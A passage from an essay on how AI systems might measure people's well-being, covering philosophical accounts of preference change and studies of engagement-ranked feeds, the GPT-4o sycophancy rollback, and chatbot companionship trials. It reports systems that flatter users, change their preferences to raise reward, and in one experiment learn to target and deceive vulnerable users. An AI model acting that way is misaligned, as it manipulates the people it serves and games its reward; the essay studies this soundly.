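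Without stretching, an unlikely theory can determine the result. If developers are 99 per cent sure that only worth counts and give interest the remaining 1 per cent, the exercises have an expected score of 9.91. A worthless game that could absorb her enough to score 1,000 units on interest would win with an expected score of 10.

Another rule avoids exchange rates by measuring how far each option falls short of the best available one under each theory, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original choice, the exercises are best on worth but fall 88 per cent short on interest, while the game is best on interest but falls 100 per cent short on worth. The songs fall short by 40 and 33 per cent, so the rule selects them, and it still does after the 50-unit game is added. This seems the most sensible of these methods for the musician. However, it requires each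 theory to have a meaningful zero, and it ignores probabilities, so a theory that developers consider almost certainly false has as much influence as the one they believe.

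## A system that changes what the person cares about

The six formulas took the musician's interests as fixed. Suppose the system can change them. Under the product formula, the technical exercises scored only 1 because her interest in them was 0.1. If the system raises her interest to 1, they score 10. She still plays the same scales for the same number of hours, so the nine-point gain comes only from the change in her interest.

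Her own songs still score lower, reaching only 6 even if the system raises her interest in them from 0.9 to 1, because it can supply fewer of them. Once a system can raise every interest to 1, n × w × i becomes n × w, which ranks activities exactly as the plain objective list did. A formula that counts only interest, n × i, becomes n, so it rates as best for her whatever the system can supply in the largest quantity, such as blades of grass to count.

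The rise from 1 to 10 isn't always a bad sign. A pupil who finds scales boring may, after a year with a good piano teacher, listen for the evenness of her own touch and enjoy it. Most people would say the teacher had done her some good. But the formula gives the same nine points to a machine that conditions the pupil, so a specification that rewards interest has to take into account how the interest came about.

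### Citizens who like what they have to do

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows children in bottles and fits each of them to a job. Embryos bound for work in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels, and painful X-rays in the cool ones make them grow up dreading the cold. Nurses show books and flowers to eight-month-old babies of the Delta caste, then set off sirens and electric shocks. After two hundred repetitions, the babies will shrink from books and flowers for life. An official tells visitors that the conditioning is meant to make people like a social destiny they can't escape, and it works on most citizens.

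A Delta who has no books and wants none does well according to hedonism and desire theory. He also meets the interest requirement, because his work and amusements appeal to him. Requiring him to be rational and informed doesn't help much, because he may know that a book can't hurt him and still recoil from it, as people recoil from spiders they know to be harmless. A list theorist can object that he lacks knowledge, and a hybrid theorist that his amusements are worthless. But a system could condition someone to love only worthwhile things, and many people would still object to the conditioning.

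### Wants that shrink to fit

People also adjust their desires to their circumstances without anyone conditioning them. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, calls a preference adaptive if it changes to fit what a person can get, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. Anyone who judged their well-being by how many of their desires were satisfied would conclude that they had little to complain about.

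A system that scores itself on the share of a person's desires that are satisfied has a reason to encourage her to give up the unsatisfied ones. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them, a score of 40 per cent. The system could work hard to get her two more and reach 60 per cent. Or it could persuade her to stop wanting the other six, which would bring the score to 100 per cent with much less effort.

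Elster distinguished adaptation from deliberate character planning and from learning. Someone who trains himself to be content with what he has is planning his character, whereas the fox's preference changes without his awareness. Someone who has tried both town and country and come to prefer the town will usually keep that preference when she can live in the country again, but an adaptive preference tends to disappear when the missing option becomes available. A system could therefore test for adaptation by offering the woman one of the six things and seeing whether she still turns it down. This test fails for the Deltas because they would still refuse books offered to them as adults, so their aversion would look like something they had learned from experience.

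Adaptation can also be good for people. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming is better off than one who goes on longing to run. Some philosophers have defended adaptive preferences for this reason. A system that ignored all such preferences would misjudge what is good for the swimmer. Philosophers have tried to specify which changes in preference should count when judging a person's good.

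### Dworkin's bar on manipulated endorsement

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. This endorsement constraint closely resembles the interest requirement, with endorsement as the favouring attitude. Dworkin used it to argue against what he called critical paternalism, which forces people into lives that others consider better. He objected less to volitional paternalism, which makes people do what serves aims they already have, such as wearing a seat belt when they want to stay alive.

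The constraint has a loophole, because force sometimes changes people's minds. If a government compels someone to pray and he becomes sincerely devout, he now endorses his new life. Dworkin therefore added that a change does not improve someone's life, even if he comes to endorse it, when the means of bringing it about made him less able to reflect on its merits. He thought threats of punishment do this. He made an exception for children whose parents force them to practise music, because they will probably be glad of it later, and if they never are, they have lost little.

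Huxley's nurses fail this condition, because a Delta cannot calmly consider whether to read. A political theorist or engineer applying the condition must still decide how much reflection is enough. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues that Dworkin's limits on later endorsement are arbitrary, and that he concentrates on profound convictions although people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and the law inevitably helps to shape them. The second point also applies to AI systems. A system that talks to someone every day will affect what she cares about, whether or not anyone intends it, and mostly in matters she has never thought hard about.

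Wilkinson (2003) rejects the constraint altogether in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*. His first objection is that, for certain important mistakes people make about their lives, the constraint is either implausible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. Suppose a doctor refuses to endorse her career because she wrongly believes that her treatments harmed her patients. It is hard to believe that her career was therefore worth nothing to her. We get a better answer if we ask what she would endorse if she knew the facts, but then we can no longer use the constraint to object to forcing a way of life on people who resist it because of a mistake.

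He also argues that no reading of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. Parfit described poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse as they age. If the old poet's opinion is decisive, poems he was right to be proud of can lose their value because his judgement has declined. But if the young poet's opinion is decisive, no one can discover that they wasted their youth. A system that keeps a record of someone's endorsements would face the same problem as soon as two entries conflicted.

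The third objection is to Dworkin's main argument for the constraint, which appeals to integrity. He thought that a life has integrity when it expresses the person's own convictions about how to live. Wilkinson replies that this does not support Dworkin's case against paternalism, and notes that philosophers don't usually treat integrity as something other people can directly compromise. If officials march a woman to a concert, she has not betrayed her convictions. This seems right about force, but less so about conditioning, because conditioning changes her convictions and she no longer has the old ones to betray.

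*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) defends the endorsement constraint against Hurka and Richard Arneson, including their argument about mild coercion. Mild pressure is the more relevant case for an assistant because it is more likely to use reminders and defaults than threats. Such pressure may leave a person's ability to reflect intact, in which case Dworkin's bar does not apply.

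### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner proposed a different solution in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). On his theory, a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if it does not depend on ignorance of facts that would change it. It is autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life are her own. Sumner designed these conditions partly to handle Sen's cases, in which people say they are content because they have never been able to expect more.

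They would discount the satisfaction of the schoolteacher whose book rests on a forged deed, at least if learning about the forgery would upset her. They would also discount the satisfaction of the Deltas, whose standards came from the nurses. But it is hard to say what makes a standard a person's own, since everyone's standards come from somewhere. Wilkinson notes that Sumner allows for genuine endorsement even after indoctrination, so an attitude with tainted origins can still be authentic.

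This is a sensible concession. A man brought up in a strict sect may examine its teachings at forty, with plenty of other ways of life open to him, and decide to stay. It would be insulting to tell him that his contentment doesn't count because of how he was raised. But a system could exploit the concession by producing an interest through underhand means, leaving the person's judgement intact, and waiting for her to examine the interest and approve of it. She probably would approve, because she would be examining it with the tastes the system had given her.

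### Reshaping values on purpose

Sometimes a person has no settled preferences to protect, and somebody has to help form them. Rosati and Arneson discussed this problem in two 2006 essays in the same volume. Arneson, who had given up his earlier staunch subjectivism about welfare, thought that desire theory implies bad advice for parents. If a child's good will consist in getting what she wants, parents who can influence her wants should give her ones that are easy to satisfy. Huxley's state does nearly the same with its citizens. A list theorist can instead advise parents to raise a child who wants things worth having.

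Rosati starts from the fact that nobody has enough time or money to satisfy all her preferences. A person therefore has to select and order her aims in a way that lets her function as an autonomous agent. This suggests judging the whole set of preferences a system helps someone form by whether she can use them to run her own life. That standard would count against the Deltas' conditioning even if every preference it produced were harmless. However, several very different sets of preferences could meet the standard equally well.

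Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, is more permissive. He wants to explain how a person's values can be bad for her while keeping the subjectivist idea that her values determine her good. On his theory, at a given time, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values. "Value" here covers desiring, enjoying and believing to be good. He writes W(x | y) for her well-being in condition x, judged by the values she would have in condition y. He says we should compare two lives by judging each by the values she would have while living it, which means comparing W(x | x) with W(y | y).

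His example is someone choosing between life as a modestly successful musician and an idle, indulgent life, which she now values equally. Suppose, for illustration, that she would rate the musical life at 8 while living it, but would grow bored with the idle life and rate it at 3. While idle, she might rate the musical life at only 2, because she would have come to hate discipline, and so she would still prefer idleness. Shogenji sets that judgement aside because it applies an idle person's values to a musician's life. He compares the 8 with the 3, the ratings she would give each life while living it. Her values are defective, in his sense, if they lead her to a condition that scores lower on this measure than another available to her. She should then reshape them, for example by spending time with musicians or becoming more familiar with the work.

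This is an attractive account of the piano pupil, and it allows a system to give advice without claiming to know what is objectively worthwhile. Shogenji suggests that a future AI program might serve as a well-informed adviser. But his definition doesn't restrict how the new values come about. Suppose the system can also condition her so that idleness never bores her, and that she would rate the conditioned life at 9. Under his definition, she would then regret choosing music, because 9 is more than 8. He allows that two lives may be incomparable if their values overlap very little. In that case she can choose either without regret, so the conditioning is still acceptable.

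Shogenji could reply in two ways. He gives no weight to intuitions about imagined cases when he assesses theories, so our horror at Huxley's society would not count against his theory. He also addresses his guidance to a person choosing her own future, and the Deltas did not choose theirs. The second reply is better, but it depends on who reshapes what a person cares about, which his theory of well-being does not cover. A developer who adopted the theory as a specification would have to add a rule about that.

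### Reward functions that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. In an assistance game, θ stands for what the person wants, and it stays fixed while the robot learns it. Here θ can change, and the system's actions can change it. It stands for the person's "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, because existing methods of learning from people do not separate these. At each step t the world is in state s_t and the person in state θ_t. The system takes an action a_t, and both states may then change, with probabilities

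T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each possible θ has a reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which gives the value of a step according to someone whose state is θ. The system has to maximise a sum of these rewards over its planning horizon, but the model does not specify which θ to use in the sum. The choice doesn't matter if a single policy, or plan of action, is best according to every θ the person could reach. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

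In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100 and being shown nothing at −100. Over three steps, a system that always does nothing gets a total of 30. A system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if he rates each step as it happens.

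Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob over three steps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | The system converts him, for 100 instead of 30 | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | The system converts him, for 300 instead of 30 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
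| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | The system leaves him alone, for 30 instead of −300 | It can lock in whatever he starts with |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on how he would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his evaluations develop | The system leaves him alone | It may allow little except inaction |
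| Myopic | Bob now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone, for 10 instead of −100 | It misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the developers choose | It depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob he could become | The system leaves him alone | It may forbid everything except inaction |

Real-time reward scores each moment by how the person feels at the time, but it can still favour changing what they care about. The system loses 110 points on Bob's first reaction compared with doing nothing, but gains 90 at each later step, so converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. A system with a long enough horizon will always bring about the change if the person's long-run average reward would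 be higher after it than it could be without it. Huxley's state plans for whole lifetimes, so the two hundred shocks are justified by this measure.

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will never find the kinds of influence that take many steps. But it may well choose clickbait, which pleases a reader now and makes her distrust later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would take that distrust into account and avoid clickbait.

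Judging a system by the person's initial preferences can still lead to harm, though it seems safer because the system gains nothing by changing the person so that they later approve of it. Suppose Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and, at the start, endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximises reward according to his initial preferences will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. The same objective can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The system urges him to become a poet and keeps him one because the young Derek wanted it, even though his later preferences assign each step a reward of −10.

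Philosophers argue about the same question without the mathematics. Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who used to care deeply about keeping certain heirlooms in the family but now enjoys giving them away to neighbours and friends. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether her former values have any bearing on what is good for her now. An initial-reward system would try to keep the heirlooms in the family. Letting her enjoy giving them away is much more natural, but a system that always served the later self's values would also serve the values Bob holds as a conspiracy theorist.

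Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguously desirable"), avoids choosing between selves. The system may follow a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all the selves welcome and gives each possible self a veto. That veto is welcome when the natural Bob uses it against conversion, but a sulky pupil could also use it against an excellent teacher.

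They conclude that there may be no general definition of the best policy for people whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people find acceptable ways to help changing friends and children without a theory of how to do it. Their examples are tiny and they chose the numbers by hand, so the results show how each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

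Later work has moved towards rules for how a system may change a person's preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values, and the layers can conflict. They argue that a system should be judged by how it affects the development of all these layers over time. Preferences should stay coherent, the person should endorse the changes on reflection, the changes should have a sound basis in fact, and the system should empower her and keep its influence within bounds that exclude manipulation. This is a reasonable list of what people want from a teacher or a friend, but because it excludes manipulation, anyone who uses it must already be able to recognise manipulation. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) raises a similar worry about whole economies,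 in which AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they had helped to create.

### Telling education from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe a second case. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic, rates nudges at 100, and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people think the trainer should nudge her. But her case has the same numbers as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on those numbers will treat the two cases alike. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no such objective can get both cases right.

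Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed counts against Bob's new enthusiasm but not Diana's, because his presumably depends on false beliefs and hers does not. Asking for consent in advance does not separate the two cases, because the natural Bob and the tired Diana both say no. Diana could have agreed to the nudges on an earlier day, when she had more energy, and that would matter to most people's judgement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preference about how their own preferences should change.

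A system can also manipulate someone without giving her false beliefs. Suppose three systems each raise the musician's interest in exercises to 1. The first plays her recordings and shows her which exercise fixes a passage she keeps getting wrong. The second secretly arranges for small pleasures, such as messages from friends, to arrive just after she practises, until she loves practising. The third stimulates her brain while she plays. None of them tells her anything untrue about the exercises, and she is glad of the result in every case, so neither her later endorsement nor Shogenji's comparison distinguishes the three. Dworkin's bar doesn't clearly exclude the second or third either, because although both bypass her judgement, she can still think about the merits of practising as well as before.

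A better test is whether her new interest responds to reasons, a condition George Sher has used in arguing about later endorsement. If she found out that the exercises did nothing for her playing, the interest the first system produced would probably fade, since it came from hearing what they do, while the other two interests would probably survive. A system could check this by giving her a useless exercise and seeing whether she enjoys it just as much.

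The test is too strict for tastes. Someone who serves a friend olives at six dinners, until she likes them, has given her no reasons but has done nothing wrong. The test is also too strict for small children, who can't yet weigh reasons. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that moral education should shape desires through habit, and parents rely on it when they teach a toddler to share. Asking what would have happened without the influence doesn't help here, because a child whom nobody influenced would have no upbringing. Dworkin's remarks about music practice are more useful for children. Parents who make a child practise leave her free to give it up later without losing much, while the nurses take books away from a Delta permanently.

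Even an interest that fails these tests may be good for the person who now has it. If the musician learns how the second system made her love practising, she may not mind and may go on practising happily, and it would be cruel to take that away from her. But developers don't have to reward the system for creating that interest. They could count her enjoyment as part of her good and still score the system only on interests she would have had anyway, or that she asked it to help her develop. This resembles the natural-shifts objective with an exception for requests, so it gives up some of the good that an uninvited teacher might do. Her requests can also depend on how the system asks whether she wants help. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the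 figures were equivalent. A system that earned points from her requests would have a reason to choose whichever wording made her say yes, so someone else would have to write the question.

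## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and approval

Companies already train social media feeds on what people click on and how long they look at it, and they train chatbots partly on which answers people rate highly. These signs of what people want are all proxies for some sort of interest, and researchers have compared several of them with other measures of how people are doing.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

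In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied which tweets this ranking chose for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, then asked the person about every tweet in random order.

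They report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary. Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and made readers feel worse about that side (0.17 SD). Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) and slightly happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to come back.

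The survey also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher (by 0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person comparing one random tweet from each set would prefer the algorithm's about 52% of the time overall and about 45% of the time when both were political. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, engagement diverged from reflective endorsement, meaning what people say they want when asked.

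It is harder to say whether the feed failed to give readers enjoyment. Anger is usually unpleasant, but some people enjoy being indignant, and the study doesn't measure anger and happiness on a common scale, so we can't subtract a reader's anger from her happiness.

An obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The tweets in the resulting feed expressed less anger and made readers happier. They also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because the ranking dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A desire theorist could be content with this feed, while a list theorist who values knowledge might worry that the reader now learns less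 about what her opponents think.

Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side. But twenty tweets are a small pool, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study covered single moments, so it can't show whether anyone's life went better or worse over a year.

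### When a longer visit is a worse one

A company might want its platform to make people happy and still fail, because it sees what they do and not what they get out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

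Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. She looks at one item after another. While she still wants to be there, each item is worth v to her on average, compared with W for spending the same time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once her interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can't always leave. With probability p an item appeals to system 1, and she goes on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of her visit, T, and its expected net value to her, S, are

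T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

as long as S is not negative. If it would be negative, she stays away altogether.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5. The platform can change its content and see T, but it cannot see S.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed, T | Net value to her, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
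| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two feeds both keep her for fifteen items, but one is worth nothing to her and the other is worth more than the original. The platform can't distinguish them by the length of her visits alone. If it makes the moreish feed even more moreish, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the highest engagement always gives the user zero net value. This could explain why some of a site's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

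In the model, raising moreishness (p) can help the user up to a point if the more tempting items are also more valuable to system 2.

The model assumes, without showing, that reflection is right about a person's good, because it treats the preferences of system 2 as her real ones. Suppose the retired schoolteacher meant to watch two videos of otters and watched eight, laughing at all of them. The model counts the last six purely as lost time. A hedonist would count her laughter as a benefit, and might conclude that her reflective self is a little too strict, a milder version of the ascetic who avoids pleasure. The model fits better when she keeps scrolling without enjoying it, because then she gets neither pleasure nor her own approval.

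### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots can learn from explicit ratings instead of viewing time, and a rating looks much closer to a considered judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it used such ratings in ChatGPT and had to undo the change within days.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which score its answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

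For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody has told the system to flatter and the main signal still scores the frank answer two points higher.

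OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. Automatic evaluations showed no problems, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the signal it had just trained the model on. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial as well.

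In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. That suggests the ratings missed what users would endorse later. They also missed whether users' beliefs were true, since a person whose doubts the chatbot wrongly confirms may never discover the error or regret her thumbs-up. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

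In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models solely to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

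Averages would hide this pattern. Suppose 70 per cent of all users press thumbs-up, and manipulation raises the figure among the vulnerable 2 per cent from 70 to 95. The overall figure rises from 70 to 70.5, and a company would mistake the harm for a slight improvement. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training of this kind *can* produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

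### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured flattery in eleven models already in use. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted commenter on each post had judged that the writer was in the wrong, but in 51 per cent of cases the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

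The researchers then studied how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people each recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and half to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

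People who discussed their own quarrels with the flattering chatbot rated themselves more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Both groups called their chatbot "objective" and "fair" about equally often. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

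Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment before *Science* published the work in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that neither a machine-like tone nor telling people the answer came from an AI reduced the effect.

These users' approval did not track two goods on the usual lists, friendship and true belief about one's own conduct. The evidence is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where Reddit users had already judged the writer to be wrong and flattery moved people away from that judgement. In the real quarrels, nobody had heard the other side, so some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right, and apologising to a bullying friend might have done them no good. Willingness to make amends is also partly a matter of what people owe to others, which Hooker, for one, keeps separate from well-being.

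It is also hard to say how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the other chatbot was critical rather than neutral. Flattery may have raised people's ratings of themselves, criticism may have lowered them, or both. The experiments do show that people trusted answers more, and wanted more of them, when the answers took their side. Training a chatbot on people's approval therefore trains it to take their side.

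### A month with a chatbot

The quarrels in these experiments last for one conversation, but some people talk to a chatbot every day for company. In one of the first large trials of such use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

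In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from any of these conditions. The first version, from March 2025, gave more prominence to effects of voice and topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. That could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier, or that lonely people turn to a chatbot more. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use and had no group without a chatbot.

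Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, such as joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their feelings and personal lives, and others discussed British politics.

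In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions a little and grown to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued, which nobody tested, the gap would have closed after about six weeks. A developer who compared ratings after one conversation would have overestimated how much more engaging people would later find the warm versions. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

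The pattern was different for attachment, which the researchers measured by asking each week how sad people felt when the conversations ended. People who used the warm versions reported more sadness, by about 6 points on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. So a system that scored itself on how much people wanted its company would score higher by creating that desire, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

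Kirk and colleagues interpret these results with Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, and conclude that the two diverged. On their measures they did, but only slightly. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month. Sadness at the end of conversations rose for everyone, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. But people are also often sad to lose something they liked, so sadness is a less clear measure of wanting than how much Berridge's rats ate. The stronger intention to seek AI company is better evidence, although it is also self-reported.

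The researchers also classified individuals by whether each person's wanting and liking had gone up or down.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues see early signs of dependency in people whose liking fell while their wanting rose. Nearly a quarter of users showed this pattern, but ratings vary from day to day, and about a quarter would show it if every rise and fall were chance, so that share can't be read as the rate of dependency. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who used a warm version and discussed their feelings, instead of using a cold version and discussing politics, about one more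 did.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, users of the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably in emotional health (a composite of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (a composite of loneliness and contact with others). People who had discussed their feelings were marginally worse off emotionally than those who had discussed politics.

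First impressions were therefore an incomplete guide to enjoyment, because they did not show how it would fade. They may have been an incomplete guide to friendship too. People felt less understood by their chatbot over the weeks, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. Social health did not get worse, so there was no sign that the warm versions crowded out friends, but ten minutes a day for a month may be too little to have that effect.

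Engagement and attachment both peaked with a moderately warm version, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the one at the peak. A company that made its chatbot warmer until engagement stopped rising would therefore unintentionally bring attachment close to its maximum too.

### What the outcome scales leave open

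A researcher can say that a proxy missed something only by comparing it with another measure, and her choice of measure depends on what she thinks is good for people. The studies of feeds and chatbots used measures that suit different theories of well-being.

| Measure | Study | Who would count it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | Kirk and colleagues | A hedonist |
| Whether people want more tweets like this one | Milli and colleagues | A desire theorist |
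| Time with real people | Fang and colleagues | A list theorist, if the time includes friendship |
| Willingness to repair a relationship | Cheng and colleagues | Nobody, though a list theorist could use it as evidence about friendship |

Suppose the schoolteacher talks to a warm chatbot every evening for a month. Her mood improves a little each time, she looks forward to the conversations, and she sees her friends as often as before. She also comes to believe, wrongly, that the chatbot missed her during the day. A hedonist would say that the month did her some good. A desire theorist would agree if she wanted pleasant conversation, but not if she wanted someone to miss her. A list theorist would find no new friendship and one more false belief, and a hybrid theorist might say that she enjoyed affection the chatbot did not have. Even if they agreed on every measurement, they could reach different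 conclusions about whether to recommend the chatbot.

Combining the scales does not avoid the choice. Kirk and colleagues combined theirs with a standard method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. This is a reasonable way to summarise a survey, but it doesn't establish how much an hour of anxiety matters compared with an hour of loneliness, or whether either matters apart from how it feels. No scale in the trial measured whether people's beliefs were true. Those who used the warm versions became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. If that belief is mistaken, a list theorist would count it as a loss even for someone whose health scores were unchanged.

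More evidence can still settle some questions. If a feed makes people angrier, they say they don't want it, and they lose friends over it, the feed is hard to defend under any theory in this dispute. Longer trials that include a group using no chatbot could also show whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness.

Training a chatbot on a better outcome, such as a loneliness score after four weeks, would still mean training it on a proxy. The chatbot could lower a lonely man's score by persuading him to stop wanting friends.

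## What developers and researchers now write down as well-being

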